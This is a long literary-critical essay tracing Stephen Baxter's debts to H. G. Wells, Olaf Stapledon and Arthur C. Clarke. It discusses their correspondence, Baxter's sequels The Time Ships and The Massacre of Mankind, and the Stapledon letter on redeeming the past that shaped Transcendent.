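# Stephen Baxter and the deep-future tradition of Wells, Stapledon and Clarke

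## What is the tradition, and how did Baxter come to it?

Stephen Baxter (born 1957) is a British science fiction writer whose novels mostly concern what becomes of humanity over very long periods. He has written sequels to two novels by H. G. Wells, collaborated on four novels with Arthur C. Clarke, and drawn heavily on Olaf Stapledon, an English philosopher who wrote vast histories of the future in the 1930s. Critics tend to trace a line of influence from Wells through Stapledon and Clarke to Baxter, and Baxter describes much the same line himself. Parts of it are well supported, but others look weaker in light of what the people involved wrote to each other.

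Baxter comes from Liverpool. According to the British Council's *Stephen Baxter*, he studied mathematics at Cambridge and engineering at Southampton, taught mathematics and physics, worked in information technology and became a full-time writer in 1995. He explains in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* that reading science fiction drew him into mathematics and engineering. He began sending out stories at about sixteen. The first to sell, "The Xeelee Flower", appeared in the British magazine Interzone in 1987, and his first novel, *Raft*, followed in 1991. Both belong to the Xeelee Sequence, his main future history (a single invented timeline shared by many stories), in which humanity spreads through the galaxy, fights a far superior species and loses.

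Baxter keeps a timeline of the series on his website, *The Works of Stephen Baxter*. The first story takes place in AD 4922, *Raft* takes place around AD 104,858, and the last entry is five billion years from now, when our galaxy collides with Andromeda. He drew up that version in 2015. He told Vector (2011), the journal of the British Science Fiction Association, that he had not laid out the parameters of the series when he wrote *Raft*.

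Baxter is listed as a vice-president of the H. G. Wells Society in The Wellsian's *Notes on Contributors*. The British Science Fiction Association elected him president in 2008 to succeed Clarke, according to the *news archive* on his website, and Pat Cadigan took over in 2020, according to the BSFA. He and his wife named their first pet, a budgerigar, Bertie, after Wells.

### Scientific romance and the deep future

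Scientific romance is the British line of speculative fiction, from Wells on, that depicts humanity on the long timescales of evolution and the cosmos. C. H. Hinton used the name for two series of essays and stories in 1886 and 1898, and reviewers applied it to Wells's early novels. Wells usually preferred "fantastic and imaginative romances", but he gave in and called his 1933 omnibus *The Scientific Romances of H. G. Wells*. After the Second World War the American label "science fiction" replaced it, until the critic Brian Stableford revived it in a 1985 history to compare the British tradition with the American one.

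SF Encyclopedia's *Scientific Romance*, by Stableford and others, gives a long list of tendencies rather than a single condition that a book must meet. Scientific romances tend to take evolutionary perspectives, and their narrators brood and observe more than they act. The books seldom feature the hero of the American pulp magazines, who conquers the territory beyond the frontier and comes back with gifts. They are also gloomier than American science fiction about whether *Homo sapiens* is fit to take part in the future. Many of their writers had served in the First World War and no longer believed in progress.

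David Y. Hughes, reviewing Stableford's book, complained that Stableford "labels rather than defines". This matters for Baxter because a writer can be counted in a tradition like this one for matching a fair number of items on a list, even if he has never thought of himself as a member. The Encyclopedia includes Baxter, mainly for *Evolution* (2002), a novel that follows the human line from the age of the dinosaurs to its remote descendants, but acknowledges that he doesn't use the term.

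The deep future is the future counted in millions or billions of years, in which species, stars and the universe itself change. Nobody could write about it in scientific terms until geologists had established how old the Earth was. SF Encyclopedia's *Far Future* recounts how Charles Lyell popularised that case from 1830, and the theory of evolution then gave writers a way to work out what changes so much time might bring. The entry also uses the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak's distinction between a "future of prophecy", which warns where present conduct leads, and a "future of destiny", the ultimate future, so remote that present concerns hardly matter to it. Very few novels join the two in one coherent history, and the entry's outstanding example is Stapledon's first novel.

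### Three books

In Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a Victorian inventor travels to the year 802,701 and finds that humanity has split into two species. The Eloi are small, pretty and childlike; they live among ruined palaces and do no work. The Morlocks live underground, tend machines, and come up at night to eat the Eloi. The traveller eventually guesses that the Eloi descend from the idle rich and the Morlocks from the labouring poor. He then travels some thirty million years further, to a beach under a huge red sun where almost nothing is left alive. The scene reflects the physics of Wells's day, when scientists didn't know of nuclear fusion and expected the sun to run down far sooner than it will. Baxter called the book "one of the first great Darwinian novels" in the Vector interview, and credited Wells with making readers feel evolution "in our guts". He thinks people can't really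 feel the truth of a scientific idea until somebody has told a story about it.

Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) covers two billion years and eighteen human species. The narrator belongs to the last of these species and tells the story by influencing a writer from the first, our own, whose brain he calls "docile but scarcely adequate". The book has hardly any characters, and its plot, as the novelist Matthew De Abaitua summarises it in *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away*, is a causal chain of civilisations rising and falling. The Fifth Men move to Venus and alter the planet to suit them, and the Ninth Men are designed for life on Neptune. Some of these species are much wiser than ours, but their wisdom doesn't save them, and the eighteenth eventually dies out too. Stapledon called the book "an essay in myth creation", and he meant it to do for a scientific age some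 of what religious myth had done before.

Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) opens with alien ships over the world's cities. The aliens, called the Overlords, end war and poverty and govern for decades without explaining why they came. They are there to keep humanity from destroying itself before a coming generation of children can develop strange mental powers, merge into a single mind and leave the Earth to join something greater. This is transcendence, the passage of a species into a higher form of existence, and for the parents it amounts to extinction. Baxter, in Lightspeed's *Stephen Baxter* (2016), compares the aliens to midwives. He most admires that Clarke tells this enormous story through a mother who is going to lose her child, as all parents in some sense do.

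*Homo sapiens* does not survive unchanged in Wells, Stapledon or Clarke. In Wells it degenerates, in Stapledon one species after another replaces it, and in Clarke it succeeds but ceases to be human.

### Letters, a library shelf and a postcard

In an essay on Stapledon's *Star Maker*, reprinted as *SF Masterwork of the Week*, Baxter writes that Wells and Stapledon were "lunch buddies" and that Stapledon's work was "a crucial link" between the generations of Wells and Clarke. Wells and Stapledon were friends, but a literary debt between them is much harder to establish.

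Stapledon first wrote to Wells in 1931, after reviewers had compared *Last and First Men* with Wells's fiction. He explained that he had not acknowledged Wells because "A man does not record his debt to the air he breathes". Wells replied that it was "all balls" to suggest the book owed anything to him, and that he wished it did. Robert Crossley, Stapledon's biographer, who found Wells's reply, tells the story in Middletown Public Library's *Interview with Robert Crossley* (2021). He adds that Stapledon's first letter complicates the story of this debt, because in it Stapledon acknowledged having read only two of the scientific romances, *The War of the Worlds* and the short story "The Star". *The Time Machine*, which looks like the obvious ancestor of *Last and First Men*, was not one of them.

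Crossley thinks that Wells's political and utopian books mattered more to Stapledon than the early novels did. Stapledon had other sources for the long future itself, including the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's essay "The Last Judgment" and the astronomer James Jeans's writings. Parrinder (2012), in *The Earth is My Footstool*, likewise holds that Stapledon's science fiction "was not written under Wells's shadow". The two men also disagreed fundamentally about spiritual experience. In a 1939 letter that De Abaitua quotes, Stapledon told Wells that Wells tended to underestimate certain aspects of experience. He meant the spiritual ones, which Wells had rejected in his youth and which Stapledon wanted back "without the silly wrappings".

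So Stapledon probably absorbed Wells's influence mostly from the general culture, much as he said. Clarke, by contrast, left a description of his debt to Stapledon.

Clarke reviewed Crossley's biography of Stapledon for Times Higher Education under the title *Last and first man of vision* (1995). He recalled finding *Last and First Men* in the public library at Minehead, Somerset, in 1931, when he was thirteen. Before returning it, he wrote a detailed synopsis of all two billion years and copied the book's five time scales. The last scale places the formation of the planets and the end of man an eighth of an inch apart. He confirmed the claim on the biography's jacket that no other book had influenced his life more. He also called Stapledon one of his two gods, the other being Wells, so both writers influenced him, whether or not Stapledon had himself drawn on *The Time Machine*.

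Clarke also recorded how he brought Stapledon to the British Interplanetary Society, a group of spaceflight enthusiasts to which Clarke belonged. Baxter adds that Clarke encouraged him to join. Clarke persuaded Stapledon to give the society a lecture, "Interplanetary Man?", on 9 October 1948. Stapledon told an audience longing for rockets that it was futile to think of exploring the planets until people had dealt with their problems on Earth. Opening the discussion, Clarke suggested that running a solar civilisation of even a dozen worlds would strain the human mind to the utmost, and that a galactic society would be perhaps a thousand million times more complex. In 1995, after watching the United Nations struggle with a few collapsing countries, he judged that "even a dozen worlds" had been wildly optimistic.

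Clarke said he met Stapledon only once. Stapledon's influence on him came through books, and Clarke was not always aware of it. When the critic Leslie Fiedler argued that *Childhood's End* made explicit what was half hidden in Stapledon's superman novel *Odd John* (1935), Clarke replied that he was flattered and had had "absolutely no idea".

Baxter also met Clarke only once, at an event in Clarke's home town in the early 1990s. Baxter had already sent him *Raft*, and Clarke had supplied a line for the cover, "a promising writer". When Baxter published his sequel to *The Time Machine* in 1995, Clarke liked it and sent him a souvenir postcard of Wells. They began to correspond, and Baxter interviewed him for magazines. In the late 1990s Clarke, by then in poor health and living in Sri Lanka, was looking for collaborators. The two worked together mostly by email and telephone, and Baxter told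 Lightspeed that Clarke sometimes rang at ungodly hours.

In November 2011, the society where Stapledon had lectured held a symposium on his philosophy. A photograph in Centauri Dreams' *Star Maker* (2011) shows Baxter handing the society's gift to one of Stapledon's relatives.

### British scale, American craft

When asked why he writes about the fate of species rather than something more intimate, Baxter told Lightspeed that "the big scale" had first drawn him to science fiction, "from Wells to Stapledon and Clarke". He then named two Americans, Greg Bear and Gregory Benford.

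In SF Encyclopedia's *Baxter, Stephen*, the critic John Clute calls Baxter "almost certainly the premier current author of the Scientific Romance" and names four traits that Baxter shares with Wells, Stapledon and Clarke. Baxter develops his stories through long evolutionary perspectives. He is pessimistic about humanity's chances of triumph, on Earth or elsewhere. He is uncomfortable with the Competent Man, the capable problem-solver at the centre of much twentieth-century American science fiction. He also has a "sweet-tooth" for endings on the scale of the end of the world or transcendence.

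This describes Baxter's books well, though the second trait doesn't quite fit Clarke. Baxter points out that most of Clarke's stories assume a peaceful world government with money to spend on space. Clarke's remarks in 1948 may fit the trait better than his novels do.

Baxter also had many influences outside this tradition. Before he was ten he was watching *Thunderbirds* and *Fireball XL5*, Gerry Anderson's puppet series set a century ahead, and in Suffolk Libraries' *Stephen Baxter* he credits them with first interesting him in imagining a future in detail. He later borrowed from his school library, which once banned him for reading the books too fast. He told Vector that its shelves ran "from Asimov through Bradbury and Clarke to van Vogt and Wells". He started writing because of Isaac Asimov's notes, in the collection *Nightfall*, on how Asimov himself had started out. Ray Bradbury's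 "The Pedestrian" was the kind of story he most wanted to write. When he was trying to sell stories, around 1980, the "widescreen hard sf" he liked (fiction that keeps close to known science) was out of fashion in Britain, but his contemporary Paul McAuley's stories in Interzone encouraged him to go on.

Baxter gave his fullest list of influences in an interview with James Palmer for the magazine *Strange Horizons*. He called Clarke an obvious influence, for "the big cosmic sweep". For prose he named Asimov, Larry Niven and Robert Sheckley, all writers in the American magazine tradition, whose "deceptively straightforward" short stories he had studied to learn how to write. His favourite author in his late teens was Philip K. Dick, the American novelist who wrote about ordinary men whose realities keep breaking down. He did not mention Wells or Stapledon in that answer.

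The omission matters little, since he often talks about both elsewhere. But the list suggests that he took his subject and his sense of scale from the British writers and learned the craft of writing from Americans. Stapledon would have been a risky model for a young man hoping to sell to magazines, because his fiction has no real characters or plot.

Baxter thinks his characters also derive from American science fiction. He told Palmer that he writes about "Dick characters, with doggedness and endurance, in Clarke universes". His example was Reid Malenfant, the astronaut hero of the *Manifold* novels, who cares about those around him and keeps going while the universe fractures. Malenfant's trouble, Baxter said, is that "he thinks he's a Heinlein character, a Competent Man", a type most associated with the American writer Robert Heinlein. That is Clute's third trait, which is supposed to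 distinguish Baxter from American science fiction, but in Malenfant's case Baxter traces it to Dick.

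## What do Baxter's sequels keep and change in Wells?

Baxter's *The Time Ships* (1995) continues *The Time Machine*, and his *The Massacre of Mankind* (2017) continues *The War of the Worlds*. Both sequels were authorised, though authorisation meant something different in each case.

### Permission and endorsement

Wells died in 1946, and in 1995 British copyright still lasted fifty years after an author's death, so Baxter couldn't publish a sequel without the estate's permission. He told Palmer that the estate liked the book and called it a "homage". The estate's lawyers praised it so warmly that he wanted their remarks on the cover.

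Britain then extended the copyright term to seventy years, and Wells's copyright expired there at the end of 2016. *The Massacre of Mankind* came out in Britain on 19 January 2017. Baxter had written it while the book was still in copyright, but by publication anyone in Britain could publish a sequel to *The War of the Worlds* without the estate's permission, so its approval served only as an endorsement.

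Baxter told Doris Elin Urrutia of Space.com in *'Art-Deco Martians'* (2017) that the family made no formal requests, but wanted a homage that took Wells's work seriously. Beyond that, he was guided by what he would hope to find in such a book as a reader.

Wells might not have agreed with the contents, despite his estate's approval. Steven Silver, reviewing *The Time Ships*, thought that Baxter had captured Wells's style faithfully but that Wells would have been uncomfortable with many of the book's social ideas.

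### *The Time Ships*

*The Time Machine* ends with the traveller setting off again and never coming back. Baxter read it at twelve or thirteen and assumed that Wells must have written a sequel. He told ShadowDance, in an interview for Bulgarian readers, that by the time he wrote his own, he wanted to write "a big history-changing novel", and Wells's story looked like a good place to start.

In Baxter's version the traveller goes back for Weena, the Eloi woman he failed to save on his first journey, but on the way he notices that the future has changed. *Book Review* (2016), a blog review, describes how he watches from the machine as the Earth's axis straightens, the planet comes to keep one face towards the sun, and the sun finally goes dark. He stops more than 650,000 years ahead and finds Morlocks, but these are peaceful and learned. They have enclosed the sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell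 that captures all of a star's energy, and they live on its dark outer side while humans live on the bright inner one. They have abolished hunger and war, and they consider the pursuit of knowledge life's highest purpose.

The traveller's guide is Nebogipfel, a Morlock who specialises in physics and the education of the young. Baxter named him after the inventor and time traveller in "The Chronic Argonauts", the 1888 story in which Wells first tried out the idea of a time machine.

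Nebogipfel explains that the traveller changed history by telling his friends about the Eloi and the Morlocks. One of them published the story, and history took a different course in which the conflict between the two species never occurred. Brian Clegg (2023), in *The Time Ships (SF)*, points out that Baxter is using the many-worlds idea from quantum physics, in which different outcomes all happen, each in its own branch of reality. This removes the usual paradoxes of time travel, because when a traveller changes the past, the future he came from still exists in another branch, though he may have no way back to it.

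Wells showed a single future to warn readers in 1895 about the gulf between rich and poor. In Baxter's novel, people receive the warning, and at least one version of humanity avoids the disaster.

The civilised Morlocks also change how a reader judges the traveller. Wells's Morlocks are cannibals, so the traveller's disgust at them seems reasonable. Baxter's traveller lacks that justification, yet he still can't bear to look at the Morlocks even after he comes to respect their intelligence. He and Nebogipfel eventually grow close, though *Book Review* compares them to siblings rather than friends, because they depend on each other and fight about so many things.

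Other histories are much worse. The traveller tricks Nebogipfel into taking him to the machine and escapes, with the Morlock clinging on. He goes to 1873 to persuade his younger self not to build the machine, but British soldiers arrive from 1938 and seize all three of them. In the soldiers' history, the war that began in 1914 is still going on, British cities lie under domes, and the government hopes to win by altering Germany's past. The soldiers have come to stop anyone preventing the invention of time travel. Baxter built this world partly from Wells's books. Clegg mentions the atomic bomb of *The World Set Free*, which works quite differently from a real one, and Wells's writing on modern warfare.

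The traveller and Nebogipfel flee to the Paleocene, the epoch that followed the dinosaurs. The war reaches them there, and after a German bomb kills most of a British expedition, the survivors found a colony. As the two then travel fifty million years forward, they watch the colony's descendants settle the Moon, make the Earth uninhabitable and leave for the stars. When they stop, they meet the Constructors, intelligent beings made of thousands of microscopic machines. Humanity's successors have enclosed so many stars that few are left in the night sky. The Constructors are gathering energy to build the time ships of the title, which will carry them to the beginning of the universe, where all histories branch off. They take the two travellers along and start a new history there, in which the Constructors become something greater still.

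The Constructors' successors return the traveller to his original history. He saves Weena, destroys his machine, and stays to teach the Eloi to farm so that they will need the Morlocks less. The decline Wells described has therefore still happened in one history, but the traveller is trying to repair it. Baxter ends the story on a cliffhanger, as he began it, with the manuscript stopping as the traveller prepares to go down among the Morlocks again. According to a closing note, nobody has found a continuation.

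In Wells, evolution changes humanity without anyone choosing it. In *The Time Ships*, most turning points result from human actions, such as publishing a story or polluting a planet. This makes the future less fixed, but it also weakens Wells's warning. If every history exists somewhere, avoiding a disaster in one doesn't prevent it in the others.

Reviewers liked the Victorian half of *The Time Ships* best. Mark Olson could easily imagine that Wells had written the book, and felt a "Stapledonian flavor" come in as the traveller got further from England. Clegg was less fond of the "cod Victorian" prose and found the ending a little over the top. Fantasy Literature's *The Time Ships by Stephen Baxter* complained that time-travel theory weighs down most of the final third. The book still won the British Science Fiction Association Award, the John W. Campbell Memorial Award and the Philip K.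 Dick Award, and Clute, in SF Encyclopedia, calls it Baxter's finest single early work.

### *The Massacre of Mankind*

Baxter thought *The War of the Worlds* also ended on an open question. Earth's bacteria killed the Martians, but they had come because the climate of Mars was collapsing, and their defeat did not change that. "The Martians have to come back", he told Space.com.

Baxter dates Wells's invasion to 1907 and his own to the early 1920s. He had added a century of new physics to Wells's story in *The Time Ships*, but for this sequel he researched Mars "as it was understood in 1897", so Mars has canals and Venus is wet. Niall Alexander (2017), in *Graphic Geometry*, quotes the afterword, in which Baxter treats Wells's novel as an alternate history that diverges from ours in 1894. In that year, astronomers in the novel see a strange light on Mars and take it for the casting of a huge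 gun. Baxter therefore doesn't have to correct Wells, because the lifeless Mars that space probes found belongs to a different history.

Baxter also drew on Wells scholarship, including analyses of the Martians' attack on London. He said the Martians' tactics turned out to resemble those of the German army at Paris in the war of 1870.

The main narrator of *The Massacre of Mankind* is Julie Elphinstone, a divorced journalist. Baxter developed her from a minor character who flees London in *The War of the Worlds*. Like Wells's narrator, she writes some years after the events. Baxter researched how the First World War had changed women's lives in Britain, and reasoned that a Martian war would have changed them at least as much. He names Wells's unnamed narrator Walter Jenkins, and nearly everyone Jenkins wrote about complains that he misrepresented them. Graham Head, in *Stephen Baxter, The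 Massacre of Mankind*, traces this joke to the critic Patrick Parrinder's suggestion that Wells's narrator is unreliable.

Between the invasions Britain has become a police state under General Marvin, who addresses the public through radio sets known as Marvin's Megaphones. Julie dislikes this, and Baxter told Space.com that the generals in the book use the Martian threat as an excuse to militarise society. The preparations also produce a much better army, which mobilises quickly when astronomers see the new cylinders coming. But the Martians have learned too, and they send the first wave of cylinders empty, as bombs. Because the army has assembled so promptly, the bombs destroy almost half of it in minutes.

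*Paul Di Filippo Reviews Stephen Baxter's The Massacre of Mankind* praised Baxter for writing a "cutting-edge" Victorian science fiction novel as authentically as anyone could in 2017, without the knowing tone that modern novels in Victorian style often have. Di Filippo also thought the book carried forward Wells's themes, including the Darwinian struggle and the ethics of imperialism. His main reservation was that Julie's hindsight reveals that humanity will survive, which removes some of the suspense. Kirkus Reviews' *The Massacre of Mankind* made the same complaint more harshly and called the novel forgettable.

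Head disagreed with Di Filippo about imperialism. He found the novel witty but ungainly, with so many references to other books that they distract from the story. Julie spends nearly a third of the book travelling to reach one man in occupied territory, and a Zeppelin later carries his wife and baby back over much of the same ground in a couple of paragraphs. More seriously, Baxter covers most places outside the West in very brief chapters, although the Martians attack the whole world, and no Black or Asian character speaks in any of the Western scenes. The novel includes some discussion of the British genocide of Aboriginal Tasmanians, but this turns into a reflection on English class. Head concluded that the book seems less aware of European colonialism than Wells's original.

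Baxter named colonialism, along with evolution, as one of the underlying meanings of *The War of the Worlds*, so he hadn't missed the theme. The trouble may be that he reconstructed the outlook of an Edwardian English memoir so carefully that he reproduced its blind spots. Wells, by contrast, had written against his own readers' assumptions.

In the same interview, Baxter said *The First Men in the Moon* would be the logical next book to continue. He wanted to use Wells's lunar society, which breeds its workers for their tasks, to comment on the gig economy. SF Encyclopedia's list, last updated in November 2025, still has only two Wells sequels.

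### War between species

In a September 2008 talk to the H. G. Wells Society, "HG Wells: No End to War", Baxter argued that Wells left two contradictory legacies. Wells came to long for an end to war between humans, but he may have believed that wars between worlds were inevitable. The text of the talk is on Baxter's website, *The Works of Stephen Baxter*.

Baxter's evidence for the longing is *Mr Britling Sees It Through* (1916), a novel that sold to soldiers on both sides of the trenches. Britling, a writer of about Wells's age, greets the war excitedly as a chance to remake a complacent society, as Wells had in the journalism he collected as *The War That Will End War*. Then a Zeppelin bomb kills an elderly relative, and Britling's teenage son Hugh lies about his age to enlist and dies at the front. Britling tries to make sense of the deaths through social Darwinism, plans for a world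 federation and religion. He decides that nobody can make life better "until we have made an end to all that causes war". By the last page his writing has broken down into fragments, with Hugh's name repeated over and over.

In Wells's fiction, meetings between humans and other intelligent species almost always end in violence. In *The War of the Worlds*, people approach the Martians under a white flag, and the Martians burn them. In "The Empire of the Ants" (1905), intelligent ants overrun an Amazonian village, and neither side tries to communicate. In *The First Men in the Moon*, the human visitors learn to talk with the Selenites, the Moon's inhabitants, but one visitor, Cavor, describes human warfare so frankly that the Selenites kill him.

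Baxter thinks "The Grisly Folk" (1921) expresses Wells's view most clearly. In the story, humans and Neanderthals meet and at once begin a war that can end only in extermination, because both want the same caves, flints and dead mammoths. Baxter calls this Darwinian conflict, a struggle between two species for one ecological niche, and considers it deeper and bleaker than human war. Wells had studied under Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley, and Baxter reads the story almost as a dramatisation of a passage in *On the Origin of Species* where Darwin says the struggle is generally most severe between species of the same genus. The story came five years after *Mr Britling*, so Wells's grief over the First World War had evidently not changed this side of his thinking.

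Baxter then turned to SETI, the scientific search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which he had recently become involved. SETI researchers were arguing fiercely over whether to send signals to other civilisations. Opponents held that some aliens must be warlike and that revealing ourselves would invite disaster. Baxter said Wells's Martians remain "one fearful model" of what people expect from alien life. He didn't show that anyone in the dispute got this fear from Wells, and a person could reach it from Darwin alone. He later put a version of the dispute into *The Massacre of Mankind*, where a scientist character from *The First Men in the Moon* wants to signal to Mars and propose peace talks.

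Baxter acknowledged one "honourable exception" to the pattern in Wells, "In the Abyss" (1896), in which a human meets intelligent creatures on the sea bed and no war breaks out. Baxter noted, however, that the story ends ominously. He said only that Wells "appeared to believe" peace between species was impossible.

The caution was sensible, because the stories don't prove that Wells believed this. An invasion makes a better plot than a treaty, which is reason enough for a writer to return to it. The violence also has different causes in different stories. The Selenites turn on Cavor because of what he tells them about human war, which is closer to Britling's complaint than to Darwin's argument. In the passage, Darwin says that competition is generally more severe between species of the same genus than between more distantly related ones. That fits humans and Neanderthals well, but it gives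 little reason to expect war with a species from another planet unless both want the same thing, as Wells's Martians and humans both want the Earth. Anyone who uses Darwin to argue against signalling to the stars would have to explain what we and the listeners would be competing for.

In *The Time Ships*, a human and a Morlock learn to live with each other. The Morlocks have a whole star's energy and want for nothing, while the Martians of *The Massacre of Mankind* are trying to escape a dying world. Together, the two novels suggest that species fight when they are short of something, rather than that they must always fight.

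### Government by scientists

Baxter has been much more direct about Wells's politics. He told Lightspeed in 2016 that Wells saw clearly what was wrong with Victorian and Edwardian society and wanted universal education, proper schooling for women and clean cities. But Baxter objected to how Wells proposed to achieve these things. Wells at that time thought democracy "a bit of a bust", and in *A Modern Utopia* (1905), as Baxter describes it, a self-appointed senate of scientific minds governs on everyone's behalf, weeds out people it considers defective and sends them to colonies.

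Baxter argued that government by a scientific elite that sorts people into categories leads directly to eugenics and the gas chambers. He said Wells couldn't see where such a government was liable to lead, and "it led, of course, to Nazi Germany". He also recalled George Orwell telling Wells that Nazi Germany was what he had been arguing for all his life.

Orwell's published view was a little different. In his 1941 essay "Wells, Hitler and the World State", he wrote that much of what Wells had worked for, including planning and state support for science, physically existed in Nazi Germany but served ideas fit for the Stone Age. Orwell thought irrational people had taken control of science, whereas Baxter blames the idea of rule by scientists itself. "Directly" is too strong, since scientists did not run the Nazi state. But Baxter's main objection doesn't depend on the history. He thinks nobody,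 scientists included, is fit to hold power that others can't take away, and he values democracy because "you can vote the guy out".

His novels are less consistent on this point. Nobody can vote out General Marvin, and Julie's distaste for his regime fits what Baxter said in 2016. But the Morlocks of *The Time Ships* live by reason and devote themselves to knowledge, and Baxter depicts their society as a success. It is close to what the younger Wells hoped for. Wells also has a small part in the novel as "the Writer", who lectures over the propaganda machines of wartime London and may be influencing official plans for the world after the war.

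Baxter thinks better of Wells's later politics. During the Second World War Wells campaigned for a declaration of human rights, and Baxter considers him very influential in the work that led to the Universal Declaration, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, two years after Wells died. Baxter told Lightspeed that Wells should be remembered for this if for nothing else. By the time of the campaign, he said, Wells had stopped prescribing forms of world government and was looking for ways to secure a fair life and a decent education for each person.

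## What did Baxter take from Stapledon and Clarke?

Baxter took mostly ideas from Stapledon, whose books, unlike Wells's, have hardly any plot to continue. Many of those ideas reached Baxter through Clarke.

### *Star Maker*

In his essay on *Star Maker* (1937), Baxter calls the book one of the most ambitious and important science fiction novels ever written, then asks whether the reader knows anybody who has read it. In the novel, an unnamed Englishman goes out onto a hill one night, and his mind leaves the Earth and wanders among the stars. He meets alien species that are less and less like us. Some worlds unite by telepathy and struggle towards utopia, while others fight immense wars. He finds that even the stars are alive. The novel covers the whole history of *Last and First Men* in one paragraph. Eventually the minds of the cosmos join together to search for its creator, the Star Maker.

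In Stapledon's *Star Maker*, the narrator and his companions discover that the Star Maker creates universes much as an artist makes sketches. One has more than one timescale, and another has music as a dimension of space. These creations are "bright but trivial bubbles" that exist only to help their maker grow. The narrator is dismayed that our lives serve only this purpose, but he worships the Star Maker anyway. He then returns to an Earth close to war. Stapledon hoped that looking at human troubles against a background of stars might "strengthen our charity towards one another".

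Baxter says Stapledon used fiction to explore his philosophy, especially his belief that humans are hopelessly ill-equipped to perceive ultimate truth. He also admits that the book is "a bit bracing", with its harsh perspective and few characters to care about. In his view, Clarke turned Stapledon's huge ideas into human stories. His examples are the bereft mother in *Childhood's End* and the growing boy in *The City and the Stars* (1956).

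The boy is Alvin, who lives in Diaspar, an enclosed far-future city where life is perfect and nothing changes. He gets impatient, finds a way out, discovers an ancient alien spaceship and learns what his people have forgotten about their place in the cosmos. Peter Nicholls and John Clute, in SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke, Arthur C*, likewise think the novel makes Stapledon's evolutionary perspective "more palatable and humanly moving". Clarke began the story as early as 1937, six years after he found *Last and First Men* in the library.

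Baxter also contrasts the two writers in a 2005 essay for the magazine *Focus*, reprinted on *The Works of Stephen Baxter*. He writes that *Star Maker* is about a quest for a god outside the universe, whereas in *Childhood's End* and *2001* godhood arises from within us. So humanity can become something like a god in Clarke's work, while in Stapledon's even a mind made from the whole cosmos is still one of the Star Maker's creatures.

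### A letter from 1945

On 27 January 2001, while he and Baxter were developing a series of novels together, Clarke sent Baxter part of a letter dated 1945. The letter's writer found his correspondent's utopia "very exciting", but asked why its intelligent animals had to forget the brutality of the past. He wanted everything to be fully remembered, and wrote that the final utopia "must somehow redeem the past, or else be something less than utopia". He didn't know how it could do so, but thought it must at least be aware of the past, so that the past could have a valued place within the whole of time. Clarke told Baxter that the phrase about redeeming the past haunted him, and asked, "does it give you any ideas?"

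Baxter has given two accounts of who wrote the letter. In the Focus essay, he says Stapledon wrote it to J. B. S. Haldane, the biologist whose essay on the far future had influenced *Last and First Men*. In his tribute after Clarke's death in 2008, he says Haldane wrote it to Stapledon, and he repeated this in 2017 in *Happy 100th birthday, Arthur C. Clarke*.

The first version is much more likely, mainly because the ideas are Stapledon's. The final species in *Last and First Men* knows the past intimately. Winston Churchill, summarising the novel, wrote that the final race "could recall the panorama of the past" (quoted in Langworth, *How Olaf Stapledon Inspired Churchill's Vision*). Stapledon thought that even a sparrow holds the past within itself, according to the University of Liverpool's *Voices to the Future*, which discusses letters he wrote for a future great-grandson. The Focus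 essay also gives a longer extract than the tributes do, and Baxter wrote it closer to the event.

The other version has some support. Stapledon was the one famous for inventing societies, and a year earlier he had published *Sirius*, a novel about a dog with human intelligence. A letter to him about a utopia of intelligent animals would not have been strange. But Haldane wrote a utopia too. SF Encyclopedia's *Haldane, J B S* describes *The Man with Two Memories*, an unfinished novel published in 1976, after his death, about a man with a telepathic link to an alien from a utopian planet. Haldane seems to have written it late in life, so it probably isn't the utopia in the letter.

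Stapledon and Haldane were certainly in touch at the time. Haldane's papers include a *Letter from O Stapledon to J B S Haldane* of 18 March 1945, about Haldane's article on the origin of the solar system, and the reply, *Letter from J B S Haldane to O Stapledon*, of 6 April. The catalogue doesn't mention a utopia in either letter, so Clarke's extract may come from a different one. Clarke knew both men and could have got it from either. The catalogue entry for *Clarke, Arthur C* records that he and Haldane exchanged letters in 1951 about a talk Haldane was to give to the British Interplanetary Society, where Stapledon had spoken three years before.

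If Stapledon wrote the letter, Baxter based his novel on a demand from Stapledon himself, but if Haldane wrote it, Baxter based the novel on a complaint that Stapledon had let his utopians forget too much. That would be an odd complaint to make about the author of *Last and First Men*.

### Redeeming the past

Baxter came across the letter while planning a series of novels about possible futures of human evolution, and the word "redemption" appealed to him partly because he had grown up Catholic. He also needed a motive for a culture of highly evolved humans who could do anything and already had everything. Stapledon's letter suggested that they might want to make up for the suffering that had produced them.

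Baxter then asked whether any technology could achieve this, and in the Focus essay he rejects two methods. The first is to erase the past, which he calls "morally vacuous". He doesn't explain why, but it would fail Stapledon's test, because Stapledon wanted everything remembered. It also leaves nobody to make amends to: if a civilisation changes history so that a child who died in pain was never born, it has removed the evidence without helping the child.

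The second method is to make copies of the dead and give them perfect versions of their lives. Baxter had in mind the physicist Frank Tipler's proposal that if the universe ends by collapsing, intelligent beings in its last moments could have enough computing power to recreate everyone who ever lived. Baxter thought this would be meaningless, because the suffering of the originals would still be "out there".

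Tipler could reply that a perfect copy of a person is that person. Baxter's objection would still hold, because even if the same woman wakes up happy, her first life hurt just as much. But the objection assumes that redeeming suffering means undoing it. Somebody who believes in heaven might say that redemption is meant to give suffering a good outcome, not to cancel it. Baxter knew the question was open, and noted that Christians have debated for two thousand years exactly what Christ's atonement meant. Stapledon was more modest than either method, asking only for the utopia's inhabitants to know what had happened and value it.

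In *Transcendent* (2005), set partly about half a million years from now, the members of what Baxter calls a "highly evolved but flawed mass mind" try to redeem the past by meddling with it. People of that age take up the duty of Witnessing, which means watching an entire life from the past. A young woman called Alia has grown up watching Michael Poole, an engineer in 2047. Poole is struggling with disasters caused by climate change, and his dead wife keeps appearing to him.

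Witnessing is close to what Stapledon proposed in the letter, but the mass mind isn't satisfied with watching. Baxter combines his two predecessors here. Humanity is about to become a kind of god, as in Clarke, but can't enjoy it because of what Stapledon said it would owe the dead. In Baxter's timeline for the Xeelee Sequence, to which the novel belongs, this period is "the high-water mark of human destiny" and the next era is "The Fall of Mankind".

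### Working with Clarke

Baxter published his first novel with Clarke, *The Light of Other Days*, in 2000. He told Palmer that the collaboration grew from his idea for a short-story sequel to one of Clarke's early works. The story eventually appeared in *Playboy*. Clarke supplied a fairly open-ended outline for the novel, and Baxter told ShadowDance that they discussed ideas and further outlines for some months before starting work.

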